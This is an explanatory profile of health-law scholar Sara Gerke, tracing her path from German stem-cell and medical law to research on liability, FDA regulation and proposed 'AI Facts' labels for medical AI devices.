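# Sara Gerke: her career from German medical law to the University of Illinois College of Law

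## Who is Sara Gerke, and how did she train and work in Germany?

Sara Gerke is a German-trained health lawyer who studies the law and ethics of medical AI, which is software that uses artificial intelligence, usually machine learning, to help diagnose, treat or manage patients. She is a professor and Corman Scholar at the University of Illinois College of Law, where she has taught since July 2024. Before she turned to AI, she worked in Mannheim on German and European medical law, and much of that work was about stem cells.

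The dates below come from the curriculum vitae Gerke posted in July 2024. Her latest title comes from her University of Illinois College of Law faculty profile, *Sara Gerke*, as of August 2026.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006–March 2009 | Law studies | University of Passau |
| July 2012 | Dipl.-Jur. Univ. | University of Augsburg |
| December 2013 | M.A. in Medical Ethics and Law | King's College London |
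| January 2014–June 2015 | Research associate | IMGB, Mannheim |
| April 2016–March 2018 | Co-investigator, ClinhiPS project | IMGB, Mannheim |
| October 2016–March 2018 | General manager | IMGB, Mannheim |
| April–June 2018 | Visiting researcher | Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School |
| August 2018–June 2021 | Research fellow | Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School |
| July 2021–June 2024 | Assistant professor, promoted to associate professor in 2024 | Penn State Dickinson Law |
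| July 2024–present | Associate professor, now professor | University of Illinois College of Law |
| In progress in July 2024 | Dr. iur. (doctorate in law) | University of Mannheim |

Much of Gerke's later work concerns American law, and a few legal terms recur in it. Tort liability is the duty to pay compensation for wrongful harm outside a contract. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show, among other things, that the doctor fell below the standard of care (the level of care the law expects of a competent clinician) and that this lapse caused the injury. If a doctor follows a mistaken recommendation from software, the court asks what a competent doctor would have done with it. Whether the software's manufacturer also owes compensation is a separate question. In FDA premarket review, the US Food and Drug Administration checks a medical device, which can be software, before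 a company may sell it. Many low-risk devices are exempt, and some health software does not legally count as a device.

### Law degrees in Augsburg and London

Gerke began studying law at Passau in 2006 and moved in 2009 to Augsburg, where she specialized in biolaw, health law and medical law. Her final paper dealt with organ transplantation and the rights of donors and recipients.

Most of her practical work in those years also concerned medicine. In August 2009 she was an intern at the public prosecutor's office in Lörrach, which was handling death investigations, suspected malpractice and breaches of the Medicinal Products Act. She then spent several weeks at the law firm Bender & Philipp in Freiburg, working on hospital planning, care rates and the ambulance service. She returned to the firm in 2012, this time in Munich, to draft and revise parts of a commentary on Germany's long-term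 care insurance statute.

Gerke received the Dipl.-Jur. Univ. from Augsburg in July 2012. Law students in Germany sit a first examination, most of which the state sets and marks. Anyone who wants to become a judge or an attorney then completes about two years of practical training and a second state examination. Passing the first examination traditionally brought no academic title, so many universities now award the *Diplom-Jurist* to students who pass it. Gerke describes it to American readers as equivalent to a Juris Doctor, the standard US law degree. The comparison is fair but can mislead, because the Juris Doctor, despite its name, is a professional degree that students earn mainly through coursework. The German doctorate in law, the Dr. iur., is a research degree that requires a thesis, and most German lawyers never take one.

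From Augsburg she went to King's College London, where she completed an M.A. in Medical Ethics and Law in December 2013. Her courses covered consent to treatment, reproduction, the end of life and moral theory. For her dissertation, which earned a Distinction, she returned to organ transplants. She compared two ways for the United Kingdom to deal with its shortage of organs: a market in organs from living people, and an opt-out system, under which the law presumes that people agree to donate after death unless they have objected.

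### The IMGB and Jochen Taupitz

In January 2014, Gerke joined the Institute for German, European and International Medical Law, Public Health Law and Bioethics (IMGB) in Mannheim. The universities of Heidelberg and Mannheim founded the institute in October 1998, and professors from both law faculties direct it jointly. The IMGB's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, describes this arrangement as the only one of its kind in Germany.

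The institute exists because German scholars had long split medical law among civil, criminal and public law, although many medical questions involve all three. With a new cell therapy, for example, public law governs whether a clinic may make and use the product, civil law governs who compensates an injured patient, and Germany's embryo protection statute, which is criminal law, may forbid some of the research behind it. The IMGB brings specialists from these fields together with doctors and ethicists, and also writes opinions on draft legislation.

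Jochen Taupitz was its managing director for almost 24 years. He held a Mannheim chair in civil law, civil procedure, private international law and comparative law from 1990 until he retired in 2019, and has been a senior professor there since. His curriculum vitae, *Lebenslauf*, lists many posts in German bioethics, including seats on the National Ethics Council from 2001 to 2008 and then on its successor, the German Ethics Council, where he was deputy chair from 2012 to 2016. He also testified before a committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, about stem cell research in 2007 and about amending the Stem Cell Act in 2008. Gerke worked on a closely related subject in Mannheim.

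She worked as a research associate until June 2015, doing research and teaching law students. She made 266 slides and revised a 163-page script for Taupitz's lecture course on medical law. She and ten others also wrote a 2015 report from a Mannheim workshop on reproductive medicine, which discussed embryo donation and the genetic testing of embryos before implantation.

She returned in April 2016 as co-investigator on a stem cell project, ClinhiPS, and in October 2016 she also became the institute's general manager. In that role she kept the institute running, a separate job from Taupitz's as managing director, the professor who heads the board of directors. By her own account, Gerke represented the institute to outside partners, organised conferences, sought external funding, wrote the annual and financial reports and supervised 24 student assistants. She remained co-investigator and general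 manager until the end of March 2018.

During this period she and Shaun Pattinson, a professor of medical law at Durham University, published "EU Marketing Authorisation of Orphan Medicinal Products and Its Impact on Related Research" in the *European Journal of Health Law* (2017). Orphan medicines treat rare diseases. Because so few patients will buy them, EU law usually gives the first company to bring one to market ten years of protection against similar products for the same disease. One company's authorisation can therefore matter a good deal to others working on that disease.

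Gerke also began a doctorate at Mannheim under Taupitz, but as of August 2026 there is no good reason to think she has completed it. Her July 2024 curriculum vitae gives the date of the Dr. iur. as "Present", so it was still in progress then. The thesis title is "Stem Cell Research – From Laboratory to Clinic in Europe". Two years later, the University of Illinois College of Law listed only her Augsburg and London degrees, and a law school would be unlikely to leave out a professor's doctorate. The IMGB's book series doesn't include a thesis by her either, but this is weaker evidence because German doctoral candidates can publish with any press.

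### ClinhiPS and the 2020 stem cell volume

Human induced pluripotent stem (hiPS) cells are ordinary cells, such as skin or blood cells, that scientists have reprogrammed so they can turn into any cell type in the body. Shinya Yamanaka and John Gurdon shared the 2012 Nobel Prize for discovering that mature cells can be reprogrammed. Doctors hope one day to use hiPS cells to replace tissue destroyed by a heart attack or a burn.

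Part of the appeal of hiPS cells is moral, because making them does not require destroying an embryo, as obtaining embryonic stem cells normally does. The project's ethicists were careful to write only that the cells "seem" to come about in a less morally tainted way, in the project description, Universitätsmedizin Göttingen's *ClinhiPS*.

ClinhiPS examined the scientific, ethical and legal conditions that would have to be met before doctors could use these cells in patients, and compared German and Austrian law on the matter. The IMGB worked with medical ethicists in Göttingen, stem cell engineers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Biomedical Engineering and medical lawyers at the University of Vienna. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded the project with €657,678. Gerke lists herself as co-investigator, but the author note in the project's final recommendations describes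 her as overall coordinator until March 2018, which suggests a larger role.

Springer published the results in 2020 as a German-language anthology, with Gerke as first editor and Taupitz among the other four. According to the contents list reproduced by the bookseller Lehmanns, she was the sole author of the chapter on German law, which runs to about 85 pages. The Vienna team wrote the chapter on Austrian law and worked with Gerke on a joint chapter comparing the two systems.

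The book closes with recommendations from the whole group. In *Naturwissenschaftliche, ethische und rechtliche Empfehlungen zur klinischen Translation der Forschung*, Gerke, Hansen and colleagues (2020) explain that they thought new recommendations were necessary because the International Society for Stem Cell Research's 2016 guidelines covered stem cells in general and did not reflect everyone with a stake in the research. The new list has 83 items, 25 of them legal. Twelve of the legal items are for the Austrian legislature, eight for the German and four for the EU, and the last advises developers to contact the authorities early. Several simply correct errors, such as a cross-reference to the wrong provision, while others would change what clinics may do.

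One of these concerns the hospital exemption. Under EU law, medicines made from engineered cells normally need a marketing authorisation from the European Commission. A product is exempt if it is not prepared routinely and is used in a hospital in the country where it was made, on a doctor's prescription for a particular patient. The directive does not define "routinely" and leaves open whether "hospital" includes outpatient treatment. A clinic that has prepared hiPS cells for ten patients cannot tell from the text whether it still qualifies. Gerke and colleagues asked the EU to define "routinely" and clarify the scope of "hospital".

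The group also proposed a separate German safety act for tissues and cells. Germany had implemented the EU's tissue directive in 2007 mainly by amending its existing statutes on medicines, transplantation and blood transfusion, and the group found the interplay of the first two complex and opaque. Under its proposal, the transplantation statute would cover only organs, which have different quality and safety requirements.

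Austria already had a tissue safety act, but a separate statute evidently does not settle where tissue law stops and medicines law begins. Gerke and colleagues found that Austrian medicines law exempted certain tissue banks from needing an operating licence, even when they made cell-based medicines that require one under EU law. They advised the Austrian authority to disregard the exemption until parliament changed it, and advised manufacturers to get the licence anyway.

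The hardest legal gap concerned reproduction. If hiPS cells can become any cell type, they might become eggs and sperm. Under the German Medicinal Products Act, human eggs and sperm are not medicines, but its drafters had natural ones in mind. Gerke and colleagues asked the legislature to state that the rule also covers laboratory-made cells that function the same way and are meant for reproduction. They also wanted to require a manufacturing licence for anyone producing such cells commercially or professionally, as long as the act continued to treat eggs and sperm as tissue within its scope. They argued that without this requirement, nothing would guarantee that producers met the quality standard for making medicines.

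More broadly, they asked for a comprehensive reproductive medicine act with rules on making and using artificial eggs and sperm. Taupitz had already belonged since 2012 to a commission on the outlines of such an act at the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences.

The group took no position on whether the law should ever let people have children this way. Its scientific section advised against trying for now, even where the law allowed it, because work in mice gave reason to fear defects. Its ethical section required a donor's explicit consent before anyone tried to make eggs or sperm from donated cells, and called for a broad public debate. The question hardly arose in Austria, where a ban on altering the human germline already ruled out using such cells for reproduction.

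The recommendations do not cover liability or patents. Gerke later took up liability in her work on AI. When she arrived at Harvard Law School as a visiting researcher in April 2018, her main topic was still artificial eggs and sperm.

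## How did she move into medical AI at Harvard?

Gerke came to Harvard through reproductive medicine. In autumn 2016, while running the IMGB, she took an online course on the law and ethics of reproductive technologies and genetics, and scored 100 percent. Her teacher was I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor and faculty director of the Petrie-Flom Center, the law school's centre for health law policy, biotechnology and bioethics. She was a visiting researcher there from April to June 2018 and worked on US patent law, FDA law, and artificial eggs and sperm.

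Gerke turned to medical AI in 2018, as her posts on the center's blog show. In May and June, she wrote about EU data protection rules in health care and about a German consent form for people who donate cells to stem cell research. In August, she became the center's Research Fellow in Medicine, Artificial Intelligence, and Law. By the end of November, she was writing with Joshua Feldman about the difficulty of defining AI in law. She stayed at the center until June 2021.

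### PMAIL and CeBIL

Her fellowship involved running the Project on Precision Medicine, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law (PMAIL), which the Petrie-Flom Center had launched in early 2018 with CeBIL, a University of Copenhagen centre for the law of biomedical innovation. Precision medicine aims to fit treatment to a patient's genes, environment and lifestyle. PMAIL dealt mainly with its "black-box" form, in which software finds patterns in large health datasets and recommends, say, an insulin dose, but nobody can explain how it reached the recommendation. At the launch, Cohen told Harvard Law Today that scientists and doctors had done a lot of work on these techniques, but legal scholars had done relatively little.

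The money came from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The foundation paid for five years through CeBIL, and the partners announced a second five-year grant in November 2023, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Project on Precision Medicine, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law (PMAIL/Inter-CeBIL)*. Cohen said that CeBIL and the foundation had approached Harvard. The wider CeBIL programme also had partners at Michigan and Cambridge. In a talk, Minssen (2019) listed its other research areas, which included antibiotics and orphan drugs, the subject of Gerke's 2017 article.

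Gerke and her co-authors describe the programme as scientifically independent. Most of her own research, on doctors' liability and software regulation, was not closely related to the foundation's drug business. PMAIL's work on patents was more closely related, and Gerke contributed to a 2019 article in *Nature Biotechnology* on what recent patent rulings meant for precision medicine.

Gerke describes her job as overseeing PMAIL's day-to-day work. She did research in law, policy and ethics, drafted reports and recommendations, and coordinated with CeBIL and other partners. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Annual Report, Fiscal Year 2019* (2019) credits her "hard work" for an especially productive first full year. Annual reports tend to praise staff, but she did publish 14 journal articles in 2019 and 2020, all with co-authors.

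She was also learning American law. In January 2019 she audited Food and Drug Law under Peter Barton Hutt, a former chief counsel of the FDA. That autumn she audited Torts under Daniel Hemel, and *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, published her first article on American tort liability. In January 2021 she audited Cohen's course on bioethics and health law. She later taught both Torts and Food and Drug Law at Penn State and Illinois.

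Cohen co-wrote 11 of the 14 articles. Her other regular co-authors each tended to work with her on one kind of question:

- W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at Michigan, worked with her on liability. He has been co-principal investigator of PMAIL since 2018, according to his curriculum vitae, Price (2025).
- Timo Minssen, CeBIL's founding director, wrote with her about the EU's AI strategy, Germany's digital health reforms and pills that contain electronic sensors. Cohen was a co-author on the pills, and has disclosed that he advised the drug company Otsuka on the ethics of one such product.
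- Carmel Shachar, then the Petrie-Flom Center's executive director, worked with her mostly on the COVID-19 pandemic, including AI surveillance and the monitoring of patients at home.
- Boris Babic and Theodoros Evgeniou, both then at the business school INSEAD, joined her and Cohen on the regulation of learning algorithms. With Nikos Trichakis, the four also wrote a 2020 piece for *Harvard Business Review* on whether AI can fairly decide who gets an organ transplant, which took Gerke back to the subject of her London dissertation.

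### Eight scenarios for a doctor using AI

In their *JAMA* article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) examined when a doctor who consults AI risks having to pay damages. There was essentially no case law on medical AI in 2019, so they reasoned from general malpractice rules. They considered eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

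Their example was a woman with ovarian cancer who needs chemotherapy. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer later turned it into an experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In the experiment, the standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks, and the AI sometimes recommends 4,500 mg. The table applies the 2019 analysis to those doses, assuming that one is right for the patient and the other injures her.

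| AI recommends | Right dose | Doctor gives | Patient injured? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | 900 mg | 900 mg | No | No |
| 900 mg | 900 mg | 4,500 mg | Yes | **Yes** |
| 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 900 mg | Yes | No |
| 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | No | No |
| 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | No | No |
| 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | 900 mg | Yes | No |
| 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 4,500 mg | Yes | **Yes** |
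| 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 900 mg | No | No |

The doctor is liable only for giving 4,500 mg to a patient who needed 900 mg. This is true whether the AI recommended the high dose or the doctor chose it against the AI's advice, because in 2019 the AI's advice was not part of the standard of care.

Now suppose the AI recommends 4,500 mg and the doctor thinks it is probably right. If she gives 900 mg and the cancer spreads, she will typically owe nothing because she followed the standard of care. If she gives 4,500 mg and the AI was wrong, she will probably have to pay. So 900 mg is legally safer for her, even if the higher dose is more likely to help the patient.

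Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way to use medical AI, in terms of liability, is "as a confirmatory tool" for decisions the doctor would have made anyway. They didn't think this was a good result. AI used only to confirm standard practice can save time but can't improve that practice, and the law gives doctors a reason to ignore AI recommendations that depart from it.

They also expected the standard of care to shift, perhaps quickly, as AI spread. Ridley reported in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that, in the meantime, they urged doctors to learn when to trust an algorithm and to get professional societies to evaluate the algorithms used in their fields. They also advised doctors to press hospitals to vet products before buying them and to ask malpractice insurers what their policies cover.

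### What potential jurors thought

Juries decide many American malpractice trials, so it matters whether ordinary people see these cases as the 2019 analysis does. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of the four scenarios in which the patient is injured, and learned that the AI system had all the relevant regulatory approvals. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, with a higher rating meaning a lower risk of liability.

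The researchers excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished, about a third, nearly all for failing comprehension checks. The results held when they included everyone. In September 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reported a repeat of the experiment, with 1,202 US adults in the final analysis. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer were among its authors.

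| What happened before the injury | Liable on the 2019 analysis? | Mean rating, 2020 | Mean rating, repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended 900 mg, doctor gave 900 mg | No | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| AI recommended 4,500 mg, doctor gave 4,500 mg | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| AI recommended 4,500 mg, doctor gave 900 mg | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| AI recommended 900 mg, doctor gave 4,500 mg | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 |

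The jurors agreed with the lawyers about the best and worst cases but disagreed about what a doctor should do when the AI recommends the unusual dose. Under the 2019 analysis, the doctor risks liability only by following that advice, but participants in 2020 found following it slightly more reasonable than refusing. Tobia and colleagues inferred that people weigh both standard care and the AI's advice. They concluded that tort law was unlikely to hold back AI in precision medicine and might even encourage its use.

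Price, Gerke and Cohen replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine*. They called the study well designed and accepted that, at least in the public's mind, AI might be closer to the standard of care than they had thought. But they pointed out that very few civil cases reach a jury, and that a judge will normally end a case before then if the doctor has clearly followed the standard of care. The law also protects doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of their profession, so older ways of practising will stay legally safe for some time after AI becomes normal. Real jurors also hear instructions from a judge and deliberate together, unlike people filling in an online survey.

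This answer works well for the doctor who refuses the AI's 4,500 mg and gives 900 mg, but less well for the doctor who accepts the AI's dose. She can't point to a clear standard she followed, so her case is more likely to reach a jury, which may well be kinder to her than the 2019 analysis assumed. Most malpractice claims settle, but both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind, so the prospect of a kinder jury could help her even without a trial.

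The jurors' preferences looked weaker in the repeat study. The gap between the best and worst cases shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, and the small advantage for following the AI's unusual advice was no longer statistically significant. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. These physicians rated following the AI about equally reasonable whether it recommended the standard dose or the unusual one. However, they all worked at academic hospitals, and both studies used only this one cancer case.

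Gerke still thinks liability is a problem. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), she explained why unclear liability could slow the safe adoption of AI.

### The update problem

Software that learns also makes the FDA's premarket review harder. Unlike a drug, which normally stays the same after approval, a learning algorithm can change each time it receives new data, so the version used to treat a patient next year may not be the one the FDA reviewed.

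The FDA had so far authorized only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A company that wanted to change one would probably need another review. That discourages improvement, because a review costs money and asking for one suggests that the current product has a flaw. The FDA could instead authorize "adaptive" algorithms, which keep learning, but they might learn something harmful. Gerke and her co-authors called this choice the update problem.

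In April 2019 the FDA published a draft framework for adaptive algorithms. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, replied in *Science* that the distinction between locked and adaptive missed the main risks. They named three:

- **Covariate shift** means that the patients or their data change. A hospital may lock software that predicts which pneumonia patients will need intensive care, and then start admitting many more elderly patients than the software was trained on.
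- **Concept drift** means that the link between the data and the outcome changes. If a better drug arrives, the same oxygen reading may no longer signal the same danger.
- **Instability** means that small changes in the data produce large changes in the output, so that two nearly identical patients may get very different recommendations.

Locking the software protects against none of these. The pneumonia program could get steadily worse even if its code never changed. This is the article's strongest point, because it means that freezing an algorithm is not necessarily the cautious choice.

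Babic, Gerke and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to focus less on planning future changes to an algorithm and more on continuously monitoring its risks, in cooperation with manufacturers. For example, a regulator could check usage statistics for signs that treatment patterns were drifting, or ask a company to retrain its model on different subsets of the data to see whether the results were consistent. All four authors contributed equally, according to the funding note in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*.

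The FDA has since made substantial progress on the narrower problem of planned updates. In December 2022 Congress explicitly gave it the power to approve "predetermined change control plans", and in December 2024 it issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices. The manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make (such as retraining its software on images from new scanners), how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Changes outside the plan can still require one.

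This is close to what Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to rely on less. A change control plan mainly covers the manufacturer's changes to the software, while covariate shift and concept drift begin in the hospital. The FDA has moved more slowly on those problems. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers describe how they will monitor performance after sale. By March, its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,016 entries, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). Researchers were still arguing for routine monitoring in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

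### Systems and explanations

The same four authors soon went further in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020), arguing that regulators should assess the whole system around a device, including the staff who use it and the insurers who pay. In an example they took from the FDA, an update lets an alarm warn of a patient's collapse 15 minutes earlier, with no more false alarms. But nurses who see nothing wrong for 15 minutes may start to ignore the alarm. They conceded that a full system review, perhaps hospital by hospital, was beyond today's regulators, and suggested starting with more tests of how real staff respond to a device and compulsory training for users.

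In "Beware Explanations From AI in Health Care" (*Science*, 2021), the four examined a popular remedy for black-box software, which is to add a second, simpler program that produces a reason for each of the first one's outputs. Because the second program only approximates the first, its reason may not be the real one, and doctors may think they understand a recommendation when they don't. The four advised regulators not to insist on such explanations and to focus on whether a device is safe and effective, which clinical trials can test.

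One objection is that even an unreliable explanation can expose a bad model. Suppose a heat map suggests that a pneumonia detector is responding to the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs. The developer can check this without fully trusting the map, and tests at that one hospital might never have revealed the fault. This is a good reason for developers to use explanations when they test a model, but a much weaker reason to show them to doctors, who have to decide about one patient and usually can't check whether the explanation is true.

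## What did she work on at Penn State Dickinson Law?

Gerke's first tenure-track post was at Penn State Dickinson Law in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where she was an assistant professor from July 2021 to June 2024. She taught Torts, Food and Drug Law, and Health Care Law & Policy, and helped William E. Butler run a research colloquium for doctoral students. While there, she published two long articles as sole author on how the FDA regulates medical AI, and began working with Mindy Duffourc on who should pay when the software injures someone.

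One of Gerke's solo articles, about labels for AI devices, began as a draft she entered in a competition. Each year the American Society of Law, Medicine & Ethics and Saint Louis University choose four junior academics as Health Law Scholars, who present unfinished work to senior colleagues for criticism. Gerke was one of the four in 2021, according to Penn State's *Dickinson Law professor named health law scholar*.

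She also joined several funded projects, including the EU's CLASSICA and OperA, which started in 2022, and an American study of the toxicity of tobacco products. In July 2024 she moved to Illinois as an associate professor.

### Gaps in American device law

In *Health AI for Good Rather Than Evil?*, dated 2021 but published in the *Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law, and Ethics* in April 2022, Gerke argued that the FDA leaves gaps in its regulation of medical AI. Some risky products do not legally count as devices, so the FDA never reviews them. Most of the others reach the market through a procedure she considered too weak.

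That procedure is called 510(k), after a section of the device statute. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The new product can then serve as the comparison for the next one, so after several rounds a device may differ a good deal from anything the FDA examined closely. A novel device of low or moderate risk can instead go through De Novo, in which the FDA sets requirements for that type of device. By October 2022 the FDA had authorized 521 AI devices, only 18 of them through De Novo.

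Gerke wanted Congress to give the FDA more power and proposed a new framework for reviewing devices before sale. She compared black-box software, whose workings nobody can explain, to acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists still do not fully understand how the drug works, but patients take it because studies have shown it to be reasonably safe and effective. Clinical trials could justify trusting black-box software in the same way.

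Gerke was most troubled by a 2016 exemption in which Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" for each recommendation. In September 2022 the FDA issued guidance that Gerke read as letting even black-box software, whose reasoning no human can follow, qualify. She thought this probably violated the statute, because doctors can't review the basis for such software's recommendations.

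She proposed that Congress repeal the exemption and that the FDA choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk products. This would close the gap, but it would also classify a lot of harmless software as medical devices and leave its makers dependent on the agency's restraint. In January 2026, the FDA moved in the other direction when it revised the guidance and said it would not enforce device rules against some software that gives a doctor only a single recommendation.

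### A "nutrition facts" label for software

The labelling draft became *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2023), in the *George Washington Law Review*. It opens with an invented patient, Alicia, a 46-year-old Black woman whose dermatologist photographs her moles and uploads the pictures to a new AI tool. The tool finds no cancer and advises another check in twelve months, but it has missed an early melanoma because its developers trained it mainly on pictures of white skin. The labelling did not mention this, so the dermatologist had no way of knowing.

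This kind of information was often missing. Gerke cited a 2021 investigation by the health news site STAT, which looked at 161 AI devices on the US market. Only seven had public information on the race or ethnicity of the people in their data, and only 13 on gender.

The FDA can already act against a manufacturer whose device label is false or misleading, because the device is then legally "misbranded". But none of its detailed labelling regulations were written for AI. Gerke suggested that the agency either amend them, which would be slow but binding, or issue guidance, which would be quicker and easier to change but not binding. She mainly wanted it to act soon. Either way, the rules would cover only devices, so software outside the definition of a device would not need the label.

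Her label would fit on one page and have eleven entries, leaving the details to the instructions for use. The sample below applies her list to BrainScope, which helps emergency doctors assess head injuries from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The FDA authorized the device through De Novo in 2014 and required several warnings and explanations, but Gerke could find no public breakdown of its data by gender or race.

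| Entry | What a BrainScope label might contain |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers | Ahead 100, BrainScope Co., Inc.; FDA number DEN140025; software version |
| Model type | Whether it is a black box, and whether it keeps learning |
| Model characteristics | Prescription device |
| Indications for use | Helps emergency doctors assess patients with head injuries; which patients it suits |
| Validation and performance | Results at each test site; whether the studies followed patients forward in time or used old records |
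| Data sets | Where the data came from, with a breakdown by gender, race and ethnicity |
| Preparation and application | Staff training; checking the device on local patients; instructions for recording the EEG |
| Limitations and warnings | **Do not use as a stand-alone diagnostic**; what to do if it gives no result |
| Alternative choices | A CT scan or standard clinical examination |
| Privacy and security | Compliance with privacy law; encryption; where to find the privacy policy |
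| Additional information | Contact details; date of the last update |

The data entry might have saved Alicia, because her dermatologist could have seen from it that the tool was a poor choice for her. Manufacturers will probably resist the entry on alternatives most, because they don't want to advertise their competitors. As a compromise, Gerke suggested that the label could instead refer readers to the FDA's website.

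### Two labels and a symbol

After moving to Illinois, Gerke expanded the proposal in *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices*, published in the *Emory Law Journal* in 2025. In 2023 she had thought it might be unrealistic to expect manufacturers to write a separate label for every audience. Now she wanted two "AI Facts labels", one for clinicians and one for consumers. She set out the whole scheme in a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release, *Paper: FDA needs to develop labeling standards for AI-powered medical devices*.

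| Part of the scheme | Mainly for | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| First AI Facts label | Clinicians | Essential facts about the device, such as details of its data |
| Second AI Facts label | Consumers | Essential facts for people without medical training |
| Front-of-package label | Anyone who needs a quick overview | Simple information at a glance, possibly with a "trustworthy AI" symbol |
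| Smartphone app | Users | A convenient way to use the front-of-package system |
| Additional labelling | Clinicians and patients | Instructions, patient fact sheets and notices that a text or image is AI-generated |

The front-of-package label is the main new idea. Several European countries already use one for food, the Nutri-Score, which grades products from A to E. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a front label for food that would show whether a product is low, medium or high in saturated fat, sodium and added sugar.

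The comparison with food works less well for the front label than for the longer labels. A biscuit contains the same amount of sugar whoever eats it, but a diagnostic tool can be accurate for one group of patients and unreliable for another. Alicia's tool might have earned a "trustworthy AI" symbol for its average performance and still have been wrong for her. A symbol would be safer if the FDA gave it only to devices shown to work across different groups.

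Gerke thinks the FDA should generally keep such devices off the market, and that manufacturers must not use a label as an excuse to sell a badly designed product.

### Would anyone read them?

Gerke responded in 2023 to the obvious objection that people do not read labels. She argued that users should still have the choice, and that without labelling standards some of the information would not be public. This is a good reason to publish the information, but it does not show that patients would be safer, because the melanoma still goes undetected if Alicia's dermatologist ignores the label.

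Her practical suggestions answer the objection better. The label could appear as soon as a doctor opens the software, with the most important facts at the top. The FDA could also make manufacturers test whether users understand the device from the label alone, as it did with Apple's heart-monitoring app. Hospitals may well read labels more carefully than individual doctors do. A hospital that sees the training data before it signs a contract can reject the tool for all its patients.

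Developers often build medical AI with data from leading hospitals, so it may work less well in a small clinic with different patients and equipment. W. Nicholson Price II, who had written with Gerke about liability, doubted that a label would solve this problem or stop doctors from using a device for unapproved purposes. Gerke accepted that labels would not fully solve the problem, but hoped that having to publish results from each test site would push some developers to test more widely.

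So far there is often little evidence to publish. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. About a quarter had not been through a clinical performance study, and only 2% of the studies were randomized trials. A label can usefully disclose this lack of evidence, but the doctor still won't know how well the device works.

Software updates are another difficulty, because a printed label may describe a version that no longer exists. For software that keeps learning, Gerke proposed a "dynamic" label that the manufacturer updates continuously, with a phone call or email to tell users about the change. This helps less when the software stays the same but the hospital's patients change. The manufacturer may not notice, and the label would then keep showing the old accuracy figures. Gerke suggested the label could call for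 one check before first use, but a hospital would have to keep checking the device on its own patients.

The FDA has moved somewhat closer to her position. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommended that labelling describe a device's data, performance and limitations, and included a sample "model card", a short summary similar to her label. In January 2026 it held a webcast on labels for AI heart devices, where researchers presented prototypes and 12 things patients need to know. According to *From assistance to autonomy*, the researchers found that information such as a device's regulatory approval and performance raised patients' trust by 14% to 19%. That is encouraging for manufacturers, but a label should also lower people's trust in a device if it is bad.

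All this is still advice and research, and there is no sign of a binding FDA rule. Another office in the US health department made similar disclosures compulsory for predictive tools in certified health record systems, but in December 2025 the department proposed dropping the requirement. Meanwhile, the FDA's list had 1,614 AI device authorizations on 4 September 2026, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, about three times as many as when Gerke wrote her first labelling article.

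### Mindy Duffourc and black-box liability

A label can also affect who pays for an injury. If Alicia's dermatologist had ignored a clear warning about dark skin, Alicia would have a strong case against her. But the manufacturer might be better protected, because American courts usually accept that the maker of a prescription product meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor.

Gerke studied the harder cases with Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar affiliated with Penn State and New York University in 2023 and an assistant professor at Maastricht University by early 2024. Gerke's July 2024 curriculum vitae lists eight journal articles they co-wrote, on subjects including generative AI, surgical video and patient privacy.

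In their longest joint article, *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024), Duffourc and Gerke asked what the United States could learn from the EU about injuries caused by opaque software. A patient will struggle to prove fault, a product defect or causation when nobody can see how the software reached its answer.

Suppose a black-box tool misses a melanoma and nobody can find out why. The patient could sue the doctor, but would have to show that relying on the tool was unreasonable. The doctor will answer that the FDA had authorized the tool and that nothing about the result looked wrong.

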